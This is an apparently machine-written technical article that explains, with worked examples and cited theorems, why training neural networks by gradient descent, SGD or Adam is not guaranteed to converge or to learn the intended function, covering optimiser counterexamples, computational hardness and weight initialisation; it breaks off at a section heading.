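# Why training a neural network guarantees neither convergence nor an accurate function

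## How a network is trained and what a guarantee would require

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. Its formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A toy network has a handful of them, and a large language model has billions. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to a set of examples or to increase some reward. Engineers use this method to train networks that recognise images, predict text and choose actions in games and robots.

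Training often works, but there is no general guarantee that it will, even when the code is correct. A training run may never settle, so that the error stays high or grows without limit. It may also settle at a low error while the network computes a different function from the one its designers wanted.

### A function with adjustable weights

In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (biases, which count among the weights here) and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinearity, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer and can't represent a curve, however many layers it has.

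Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger (2025), in *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(1·x + 2) − 3·ReLU(−1·x − 2) + 0

At x = 2, the hidden units receive 4 and −4, ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, and the output is 12. The formula has seven weights (1, 2, −1, −2, 3, −3 and 0), and the same code with different weights computes a different function.

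To train the network we need a measure of how wrong it is. The training loss is the average error over the training data, and a standard choice is the mean squared error. For M examples, each an input xₘ with a desired output yₘ,

L(w) = (1/M) · Σ (f(xₘ; w) − yₘ)²

where w stands for all the weights together. If the data consist of one example, x = 2 with desired output 10, the loss of the little network is (12 − 10)² = 4.

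### Gradient descent, mini-batches and Adam

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and then repeats:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate. In the example, the output weight 3 on the first hidden unit has slope 16, that unit's input weight has slope 24, its bias has slope 12, and the output bias has slope 4. The second hidden unit outputs zero at x = 2, so its three weights have slope 0 and do not change. One step with η = 0.01 lowers the network's output from 12 to about 9.62 and the loss from 4 to about 0.15.

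The update uses only local information, the slopes of the loss at the current weights. These slopes don't indicate whether a much better setting lies elsewhere or whether the slopes will be the same after the step.

A data set may hold millions of examples, and computing the exact gradient would require going through all of them for every step. Practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which averages the gradient over a small random sample called a mini-batch. With a million examples and batches of 100, one pass through the data yields 10,000 steps instead of one. Each step takes less computation but is noisier, because the gradient on a batch is only an estimate of the gradient on the whole data set.

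Adam (short for adaptive moment estimation) is a widely used refinement. It keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. In outline the update is

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging the gradients smooths out some of the batch noise. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes between weights. After Adam's correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, the first step moves every weight with a nonzero slope by about η, whether that slope is 24 or 4.

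The learning rate, the batch size, the number of layers (the depth) and the number of units in each layer (the width) are hyperparameters, settings that are chosen before training and not learned during it. The initialisation is the rule for drawing the starting weights, or the starting weights themselves. Halverson (2026) stresses in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that different draws give different functions, and that there is no more reason to call one draw "the" network than another. The random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random draws, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A run is one complete training of one network, with one seed and one set of hyperparameters.

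### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning applies when nobody can supply the right output for each input. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to its next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

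The aim is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward of r that arrives k steps from now counts as γᵏ·r, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total from state s onwards when the agent follows that policy.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In A the agent can stay, which earns 1, or move to B, which earns 0. In B the only action earns 2 and leaves the agent in B.

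Adding up an endless series of rewards is unnecessary, because the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. This is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. For B it reads V(B) = 2 + 0.9·V(B), so V(B) = 20. Under the policy "always stay", V(A) = 1 + 0.9·V(A), so V(A) = 10. Under "always move", V(A) = 0 + 0.9·20 = 18. A policy that tosses a fair coin in A gets V(A) = ½·(1 + 0.9·V(A)) + ½·(0.9·20), which comes to about 17.3.

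Moving is best here, although it gives no immediate reward. With γ = 0.4, staying is better, with a value of 1.67 compared with 1.33 for moving. The correct value function therefore depends on both the policy and the discount factor.

Actions can have values too. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, with γ back at 0.9, Q(A, move) is 18 and Q(A, stay) is 1 + 0.9·18 = 17.2. Given these values, the best policy is to take the action with the higher Q in each state.

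A person can solve the equations for two states on paper, and Murphy gives the general solution for any finite table of states whose rewards and transitions are known. A game screen or a robot's camera has far too many states for a table, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of its value. A second network may represent the policy. The value network has no true values to learn from, so many methods train it towards the observed reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. This can make the estimates diverge.

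### Four premises

Zhao lists three conditions that must all hold before we can expect a trained network to compute the function its designers intended. The class of networks must contain or closely approximate a good predictor, training must find weights that do well on the training objective, and the resulting function must keep performing well on new data. The argument also needs a fourth premise, between the first two, that the training objective favors the good predictor.

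1. Some setting of the weights computes the intended function, to within an acceptable error.
2. The training loss is lowest at that setting.
3. Training reaches that setting.
4. Agreement with the intended function on the training data extends to new inputs.

If all four hold, the trained network does what its designers wanted. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning, where the intended function is either the value function of some policy or the policy that the designers want, and the training objective is built from rewards.

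A simple case supports the premise about the loss. Jentzen and colleagues observe that if every label in the data comes from the intended function without noise, that function fits every example exactly and has a loss of zero. Squared error cannot be negative, so no function has a lower loss. The intended function is therefore a minimiser, though there may be others. If the network can only approximate the intended function, the loss at the closest setting is small but not zero, and another setting may well have a lower loss.

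The last premise is needed because more than one function can have the lowest loss. If three examples pair the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the desired outputs 0, 1 and 2, the functions x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit them perfectly, but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Zhao draws a corresponding distinction between empirical risk, the average loss on the sample in hand, and population risk, the average loss on fresh draws from the source of the data, and a computer can calculate only the empirical risk.

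Jentzen and colleagues remark that training typically aims for weights whose loss is close to the minimum rather than exactly at it, and that the resulting weights are typically not a minimum. Whether the loss is close enough depends on how the function behaves in that region, which can't be determined from the loss value alone.

### What universal approximation theorems prove

People who argue that neural networks can learn anything often cite a universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a founding version in 1989 for continuous sigmoidal activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the theorem in that form. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus, Schocken and others later extended the result to non-polynomial activations in general, including ReLU. In Zhao's version, for any continuous target function, any closed and bounded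 region of inputs, and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output stays within ε of the target everywhere in the region. Halverson cites a similar theorem by Yun and colleagues for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

For the one-input case, Zhao constructs a network from threshold units, which output 0 below a breakpoint and 1 from the breakpoint on. Zhao divides the interval from 0 to 1 into small cells, puts a breakpoint at each boundary, and gives each unit an output weight equal to the change in the target since the previous boundary. The weighted outputs add up to a step function that approximates the target. If the target never changes faster than 2 per unit of input, about 200 cells keep the step function within 0.01 of it.

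The construction sets the network's weights from the target function's values at the boundaries, so those values must already be known. The proof uses no data, loss or gradient. Gradient descent could not place the breakpoints of such a network, because a threshold unit is flat on both sides of its jump and the slope with respect to the breakpoint is therefore zero almost everywhere. Smooth activations remove that obstacle, but the theorem for them still proves only that an approximating network exists.

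The theorem puts no limit on the number of units a network may need. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid as fine as the one above has 200¹⁰ cells, or about 10²³. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that, for a restricted class of functions defined by their frequency content, a network with k hidden units can reduce the average squared error to the order of 1/k without any grid. This makes it more plausible that suitable weights exist for networks of practical size, but it doesn't show how to find them.

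Halverson notes that the theorem does not specify how many neurons a given accuracy requires or how to find the good parameters. Universal approximation therefore supports only the first of the four premises. It does not show that the training loss is lowest at the good parameters, that gradient descent or Adam reaches them from a random start, or that a network that matches the examples also matches the target function between them.

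### What counts as set up correctly

Many runs fail because of simple mistakes, such as a sign error, shuffled labels, or images scaled differently in training and in use. We can learn little from these failures about whether training itself can be trusted. To set them apart, we say a network is set up correctly when three conditions hold.

The code correctly implements the intended network, loss and update. The gradients are also correct, which one can check numerically. In the seven-weight example, raising the output weight from 3 to 3.001 raises the loss from 4 to about 4.016, a slope of 16, which agrees with the formula. The labels or rewards are the ones the designers intended, and the inputs are of the kind the network will receive in use.

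The definition does not require good hyperparameters or a lucky seed. A program can implement gradient descent correctly with a learning rate of either 0.1 or 0.01, and the code alone does not show in advance which rate will train the network. In the seven-weight example, a first step at 0.1 changes the output from 12 to −0.4 and leaves both hidden units at zero for that input, even though the program has no bugs.

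## What convergence means and what has been proved

The premise that training reaches the best setting of the weights is a claim about convergence. Researchers use that word for at least five different claims, and a proof of one often leaves the others open:

- The loss settles. It approaches some fixed value, which may be high.
- The gradient goes to zero, so the steps become very small.
- The weights settle, each at its own fixed number.
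- Training reaches a global minimum, a setting with the lowest training loss the network can attain.
- The computed function settles, so the output for any given input stops changing.

If the weights converge, so do the loss and the function, since both vary continuously with the weights. But the loss and the function can converge even if the weights don't. For example, doubling a hidden ReLU unit's input weight and bias and halving its output weight doesn't change the function, so 3·ReLU(x + 2) equals 1.5·ReLU(2x + 4) for every x. The weights could keep changing in this way forever without changing any output.

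*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a case where some of the five claims hold and others fail. The network has two ReLU units and two training examples, the input −1 with label −1 and the input 1 with label 1. The sign of the output is the predicted label. The loss on each example is e^(−label × output), which falls as label × output grows but never equals zero. Once gradient descent has classified both examples correctly, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero without reaching it, and the gradient also goes to zero. The weights never converge, because they grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the outputs grow with them.

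The input at which the predicted label flips converges to the midpoint, 0, but from almost every starting point its distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Someone who monitored only the loss would stop training long before the flip point got close to 0.

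### The descent lemma

Most proofs about gradient descent start from one inequality, the descent lemma. It bounds how much a single step lowers the loss.

Write g for the gradient at the current weights w and ‖g‖ for its length. Move from w in the direction −g, and let s measure how far along we are, from s = 0 at the start to s = η at the end of the step. At the start the loss changes at the rate −‖g‖² per unit of s. Now suppose that the curvature of the loss is nowhere greater than some number K. Then this rate can rise by at most K‖g‖² per unit of s, so at s it is at most −‖g‖² + s·K‖g‖². Adding up the changes from 0 to η gives

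L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η·(1 − ηK/2)·‖g‖²

If η is below 2/K, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. If η is at most 1/K, the bracket is at least ½, and each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)·‖g‖².

The loss can't fall below its lowest possible value L*, so all the decreases together come to at most L(w₀) − L*, where w₀ is the starting point. After T steps, therefore,

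smallest ‖g‖² seen so far ≤ 2·(L(w₀) − L*) / (η·T)

With a starting loss of 4, L* = 0, K = 10 and η = 0.1, a thousand steps guarantee that the gradient was at most 0.28 long at some step. Lowering that bound to 0.028 takes a hundred thousand steps.

The same sum shows that the gradient goes to zero in the long run. The loss also converges, because it keeps falling and is bounded below. The lemma guarantees nothing more, so its conclusion can hold even when training ends at a bad stationary point. Suppose two training examples have the desired outputs 10 and 0, and every hidden unit of a ReLU network outputs zero on both. Only the output bias then has a nonzero gradient. Gradient descent moves it to 5 and stops there with a gradient of zero and a loss of 25, even if other weights would fit both examples perfectly.

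Both premises also often fail for neural networks. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, remark that bounded curvature almost never holds for neural networks, and give deep ReLU networks with the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) as a case where it fails. An example with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = a·b·x, with one example x = 1 and desired output 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², and its curvature in the direction of a is 2b², which is 2 at b = 1 and 20,000 at b = 100, so no single K covers all weights. The lemma still holds inside any region where the curvature stays below some K, as long as the steps stay inside it, but nobody knows that K before training. Networks also often train well at learning rates that violate the premise on η.

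### Why noisy training never comes to rest

The lemma assumes exact gradients, but SGD uses noisy estimates from mini-batches. With a constant learning rate, this noise alone keeps the weights from settling, even on the simplest loss.

Take the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x. Suppose each measured gradient is x + ξ, where ξ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ². One step gives

x ← (1 − η)·x − η·ξ

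The step multiplies the existing variance of x by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ². The variance V stops changing when V = (1 − η)²·V + η²σ², which gives

V = ησ² / (2 − η)

For η = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is about 0.053. The average loss settles at about 0.026, but x keeps jittering around the minimum at a typical distance of 0.23, however long training runs.

A smaller learning rate lowers this noise floor but slows the approach to the minimum. At η = 0.01 the variance is about 0.005, but shrinking the initial distance from the minimum a hundredfold takes about 460 steps instead of 44. The usual compromise is to lower the learning rate as training proceeds. With η = 1/t at step t, x equals minus the average of the noise so far, and its variance is σ²/t, which goes to zero. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave the classical conditions for such schedules in 1951. The learning rates must add up to infinity,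 so that training can cover any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise on x goes to zero.

Adam has the same limitation. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) cites a proof that Adam and related methods do not converge to any point if their learning rates stay above some positive number.

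An exception occurs when some setting of the weights fits every example exactly. Every mini-batch then has zero gradient at that setting, so the noise disappears as training approaches it. If the noise in the toy problem has standard deviation |x| instead of 1, each step multiplies the average of x² by (1 − η)² + η². For η = 0.1 this factor is 0.82, so x goes to zero even though the learning rate is constant.

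### Adam can converge to the worst point

The Adam optimizer can fail to converge even on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and has no bad local minima. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba included a proof that it converges on such problems when they introduced Adam in 2015, but Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found an error in the proof and gave a counterexample to the claim in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*.

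The claim concerned regret, which is defined for a loss function that can change at each step, as it does when each step uses a new mini-batch. The regret after T steps is the method's total loss minus the lowest total loss that any single parameter setting would have had over those steps. A method converges in this sense if its regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

The counterexample has one weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. If a step takes x outside this interval, the method moves it back to the nearer end. The loss is C·x on the first of every three steps and −x on the other two, with C greater than 2. The three losses add up to (C − 2)·x, so the best point is x = −1. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine what fraction of the old running averages m and v the method keeps at each step. Reddi and colleagues take β₁ = 0, so that m is the current gradient, and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²).

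For C = 3 this makes β₂ = 0.1, and one can follow the cycle by hand. Once v has fallen into its repeating pattern, each step moves x by the following multiples of the learning rate:

| Slope at this step | Adam's v | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

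Gradient descent correctly moves towards −1. Adam divides the large slope by a large √v, reducing it to about the size of the small ones. By the time the small slopes arrive, the large slope's contribution to v has mostly decayed, so dividing by √v barely shrinks them. The two small slopes together outweigh the reduced large one, so Adam drifts to x = +1, the worst point in the interval, and its average regret tends to ⅔ per step.

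Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad as a fix. It divides by the square root of the largest v seen so far, so the divisor doesn't shrink again after a rare large gradient. In the example, all three slopes get the same divisor, and the net movement is towards −1 again.

The value β₂ = 0.1 is far from Adam's usual 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues also prove that a counterexample exists for every fixed pair with β₁ < √β₂, a condition that the usual settings satisfy. They prove that the failure persists when the losses arrive in random order, too. Their construction needs a very large slope when β₁ or β₂ is close to 1. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removes both the condition β₁ < √β₂ and the need for large slopes. It uses the same three-step cycle with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, and shows that for any β₁ and β₂ below 1, a small enough δ sends Adam to the wrong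 end. The result extends to AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and to the newer optimiser Muon.

Heilman and Mohanty give a formula for the net drift per cycle. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings used for GPT-3, Adam fails in this family only if the large slope lies between 2 and about 2.003, and even then the average regret is below 0.002 per step. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but this example would do little harm at those settings.

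*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) also objects that Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then choose a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings. A practitioner starts with the problem and can tune the settings afterwards. Heilman and Mohanty report proofs that, once the functions in the problem are fixed, some choice of β₁ and β₂ makes Adam converge. This fits Reddi and colleagues' own conclusion that safe settings depend on the problem.

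In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that AMSGrad's convergence proof treated hyperparameters as equal when they are not, and supplied a new proof. The guarantee covers convex problems. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes simple non-convex problems where AMSGrad converges to a local maximum. Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad, according to Heilman and Mohanty.

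### Saddle points and local minima

For a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex, and gradient descent may reach two other kinds of stationary point.

A saddle point is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, like the origin for the loss (x² − y²)/2. On this loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η. A run that starts with y exactly 0 converges to the saddle. Any other run escapes, but this can take many steps. With η = 0.1, y takes 73 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1.

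Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent avoids saddle points from all starting points except a set of zero volume, under conditions that included bounded curvature and a small learning rate. The proof requires that the update never map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume, because otherwise many starting points could end up on the few paths that lead into a saddle. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that this property holds at almost every learning rate for networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and common activations, including ReLU. Their result brings the saddle-point theorem much closer to networks people use, but it still doesn't limit how long a run may stay near a saddle.

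Local minima are harder to rule out. The ReLU network above that got stuck at a loss of 25 is at a local minimum, since no small change to its weights lowers the loss. The weight settings where it gets stuck fill a region of positive volume, so a theorem about almost every starting point doesn't exclude them.

Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, recall that networks without a nonlinearity have no bad local minima but that nonlinear networks in general do. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, show that for ReLU and similar activations these minima form a hierarchy. For every local minimum of a small network, all larger networks have a local minimum that computes the same function. A large network therefore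 has imperfect solutions at several distinct levels of loss. The proof that these minima exist doesn't establish whether a training run ends in one of them.

### Finding the best weights is computationally hard

Perhaps a cleverer method than gradient descent could always find the global minimum. Complexity theory makes this unlikely.

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) considers the problem of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has weights that bring its total error on a given data set to a given threshold or below. The paper proves that this problem is complete for a class of problems called the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ).

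*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines the class ∃ℝ through one central problem, which is to decide whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, the answer for "x² = 2 and x < y" is yes. A problem is complete for ∃ℝ if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently.

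The training question belongs to that class because the weights are unknown real numbers and fitting the data imposes polynomial conditions on them. For the hard part of the proof, the reverse direction, Bertschinger and colleagues show how to turn any system of polynomial conditions into a data set that a network can fit only if the system has a solution.

The class ∃ℝ contains NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe ∃ℝ is strictly larger. A fast method that always answered the training question correctly would therefore also solve every problem in NP quickly, which few computer scientists think possible.

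An earlier proof by Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow relied on network architectures designed to be difficult. The newer proof needs only a fully connected network with ReLU units, two inputs and two outputs, 13 distinct labels and a threshold of zero. With a single output, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that some data sets of whole numbers require irrational weights for an exact fit, so a computer that stores weights as ordinary decimals cannot store the solution exactly.

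These worst-case results establish that any fast method must fail on some data sets. The data sets in the proof were constructed to encode equations, and photographs or sentences need not have that structure. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that specialised heuristics work well in practice on another ∃ℝ-complete problem, placing guards so that they see every corner of an art gallery. They also note that the training problem is easy when the hidden units outnumber the examples and no input appears with two different labels, because an exact fit then always exists.

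The results also don't fully cover approximate training. Coming close to the best error may be enough, and as far as Bertschinger and colleagues know, it is an open question whether an approximate version of the problem lies in NP. The hardness results concern only training error and don't directly imply anything about how well a trained network handles new inputs.

### Large ReLU networks that miss the global minimum

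The hardness results do not settle whether SGD and Adam find the best weights on typical data. For one broad setting, Do and colleagues prove that both methods almost surely fail to find them.

Their theorem concerns a sequence of ReLU networks whose number of weights grows without limit while the number of inputs stays fixed. The loss is the mean squared error, no two training inputs coincide, and the starting weights are random, for instance normally distributed. The theorem also assumes that, with probability tending to one, no setting of the weights achieves zero loss. Under these conditions, with probability tending to one, the loss stays a fixed distance above its lowest possible value however long training runs. The theorem covers SGD and eight variants, including Adam and AMSGrad.

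The result also holds for every choice of learning rates, because some hidden units in the first layer start out inactive, meaning that they output zero for every input in the permitted range. Their slopes are then zero as well, so they stay inactive throughout training whatever the learning rates. The wider the layer, the more likely it is that at least three units start this way.

Three spare ReLU units are enough to build a narrow bump around a single training input. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3) forms a tent between 1 and 3. As long as the network gets some example wrong, adding a small bump at that example would reduce the error. If three units stay inactive, the lowest loss that training can reach is therefore strictly higher than the lowest loss possible with all units available.

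The width at which this takes effect depends on the number of inputs. If a unit has one input between 0 and 1, and its weight and bias are drawn from the same normal distribution, the unit is inactive with probability ⅜. In a layer of 20 such units, at least three are inactive in 99.3% of draws. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the probability per unit is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the unit has to be inactive for every possible image. The argument from width does not apply to any layer that anyone could build with that many inputs. A unit may still be inactive on every image in a particular data set, but the proof does not cover such units.

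If the networks grow deeper instead of wider, a whole layer can be dead, meaning that it outputs zero whatever it receives. Cheridito and colleagues had analysed this earlier. In a layer of two units fed by two others, all six weights and biases are negative with probability 1/64 when each sign is equally likely, and the layer is then dead. Among 100 such layers, the chance that at least one is dead is 79%. The network then computes a constant, and SGD cannot get it out of that state. Training from several random starts helps, but Cheridito and colleagues show that the number of starts has to grow fast enough with the size of the network.

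Do and colleagues note that missing the global minimum doesn't mean that training fails, since the loss may end up only slightly above the best possible one. Jentzen and Riekert, who had proved a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer, cite work on simplified cases where the loss provably approaches the best value as the network widens. One such case is a network with one input in which only the biases are trained. If SGD works for large ReLU networks of this kind, it must do so by finding settings that are good but not optimal.

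### Very wide networks that reach zero loss

Another group of theorems shows that gradient descent on very wide networks drives the training loss to zero, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The core of the argument is a short addition to the descent lemma.

Let r be the list of errors on the M training examples, so that the loss is L = ‖r‖²/M. Let J be the table that records, for each example and each weight, how fast the output on that example changes with that weight. The gradient of the loss is then (2/M)·Jᵀr, and its squared length satisfies

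‖∇L‖² = (4/M²)·rᵀJJᵀr ≥ (4λ/M)·L

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix JJᵀ. If λ is positive, small changes to the weights can correct any pattern of errors, and the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. There are no saddle points or bad local minima in such a region. Putting this into the descent lemma with η at most 1/K gives

L after the step ≤ (1 − 2ηλ/M)·L before the step

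so the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. If that factor is 0.99, a thousand steps cut the loss more than 20,000-fold.

It remains to show that λ stays positive during training, and the proofs do this by assuming a very wide network. In such a network each weight contributes little, so a tiny change to every weight is enough to fit the data, and J hardly changes during training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width the matrix JJᵀ, which they named the neural tangent kernel, stays constant throughout training. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026) summarise the extensions to finite networks in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*. Simon Du and colleagues proved convergence to a global minimum in 2019 for deep residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved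 it for SGD on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples and, in Allen-Zhu's proof, with the depth as well.

These theorems don't contradict the one by Do and colleagues, because the assumptions exclude each other. Do and colleagues assume that no setting of the weights gives zero loss. The wide-network theorems need a network that can fit every example, since λ can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as examples. For instance, if 375 of a layer's 1,000 units never respond, the other 625 may still fit 100 examples perfectly. Using the idle units to add a bump could not then improve the fit, because the loss is already zero. When the best loss is above zero, each idle unit could have been used to lower it.

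The wide-network theorems also apply only to a narrow range of networks. Zheng and colleagues note that the guaranteed speed depends on λ, which gets worse with depth. They also cite a 2019 result by Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica that the random variation in the kernel grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. If a network's depth is not small compared with its width, the assumption that JJᵀ stays nearly constant fails, and the guarantee no longer applies.

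## How the starting weights decide whether a network can learn

The proofs for very wide networks assume that the starting weights come from a suitable random distribution. The choice of distribution can also determine whether training makes any progress in networks of ordinary width.

### Equal weights stay equal

Starting every weight at the same value is the simplest choice, but it can keep hidden units identical throughout training. Take a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units, with all four weights at 0.5 and no biases. For the input x = 2, each hidden unit outputs 1, and so does the network. If the desired output is 3, the slope of the squared error is 2·(1 − 3)·1 = −4 for each output weight and 2·(1 − 3)·0.5·2 = −4 for each input weight. The two units therefore get the same update at this step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Adam doesn't help, because equal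 gradients produce equal running averages and equal steps.

A layer of a thousand identical units can compute only what a single unit could. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) uses the target |x|, which two different units fit exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A single unit with an output bias can't fit it, because its output can't both fall and rise as x increases. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with desired outputs 1, 0 and 1, its lowest possible mean squared error is 1/6, and a thousand identical units do no better.

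Starting every weight at zero is worse, because training can then change only the output bias. The output weights have zero slope because the hidden units output zero, and the input weights have zero slope because the output weights are zero.

The starting weights have to differ from one another, and drawing them at random is the easiest way to ensure that. The next choice is how large to make them.

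### How the signal changes from layer to layer

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) works out how the size of the weights affects the signal in a deep ReLU network. Suppose every layer has n units, the biases start at zero, and the weights are drawn independently from a distribution with variance v that is symmetric around zero.

A unit first computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the cross terms cancel because the weights are independent and have mean zero. The mean of y² is therefore n·v times the mean of x². Positive and negative values of y are equally likely, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, which removes half of the mean square. Together this gives

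mean square after a layer = (n·v/2) · mean square before it

The factor applies again at every layer, so a small departure from 1 becomes a huge change in a deep network:

| Weight variance v | Factor per layer | Mean square left after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(3n) | 1/6 | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1/n | 1/2 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2/n | 1 | 1 |
| 4/n | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

The typical size of the signal is the square root of the mean square. With variance 1/n, it falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of its original size after 30 layers, so the network's output hardly depends on its input. With variance 4/n, it grows about 33,000-fold, which can make the loss overflow.

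The gradient passes backward through the same layers. Each unit's output feeds into all m units of the next layer, so the slope of the loss with respect to that output is a sum of m terms, each a weight times the slope at the corresponding unit. ReLU passes the slope back only where its input was positive, so on average half of the mean square gets through. If we treat the slopes and the weights as independent, as He and colleagues do, each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradient by m·v/2. When the layers have equal width, this is the same factor as for the forward signal.

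The slope for a weight is the product of the forward signal entering it and the backward slope arriving at its output. A weight near the input receives a strong forward signal, but its backward slope has been weakened by passing through almost the whole network. The reverse is true near the output. These effects balance, so slopes shrink by about the same amount in every layer. With variance 1/n and 30 layers, each layer's slopes shrink by a total factor of more than 20,000, and no part of the network can learn at a normal pace.

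### The Glorot and He rules

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, had earlier carried out the same calculation for activations such as tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line of slope 1 around zero. Such an activation doesn't discard half of the mean square, so the factors are n·v for the forward signal and m·v for the gradient. Both factors equal 1 only if n = m. As a compromise, Glorot and Bengio proposed

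v = 2/(n + m)

This is the Glorot rule, also called Xavier initialisation after Glorot's first name. For a layer with 100 inputs and 400 units, the rule gives v = 0.004. The layer then multiplies the forward mean square by 0.4 and the backward one by 1.6.

Many people at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). Even without ReLU, five layers of equal width then reduce the signal's mean square to 0.4% of its original value. Glorot and Bengio found that layers in tanh networks scaled small changes in their input by an average factor of about 0.5 with this rule and 0.8 with their own.

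For ReLU, He and colleagues set v = 2/n, which makes the forward factor 1. Setting v = 2/m instead makes the backward factor 1, and they show that either choice is enough. Suppose a layer of 100 units feeds one of 400, which feeds another of 100. With v = 2/n, the first set of weights multiplies the mean square of the gradient by 4 and the second multiplies it by ¼. Over the whole network, the product of these factors is the ratio between the first and last widths, which doesn't grow with depth.

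The variance calculation describes the network only before its first update, so a good variance doesn't make every activation safe. Glorot and Bengio also trained networks with the sigmoid activation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Early in training, the random features in the hidden layers are of little use for the task, and the output layer can reduce the loss by relying on its biases. According to Glorot and Bengio, the gradient then pushes the top hidden layer's outputs towards zero. The sigmoid is flat there, which blocks the gradient, whereas tanh is steepest at zero. Starting from the older rule, a network with four hidden layers eventually escaped this state, but one with five stayed in it for the whole run. Sigmoid networks whose starting weights came from earlier unsupervised training, which uses data without labels, didn't get stuck this way.

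### A 30-layer network that one rule stalls

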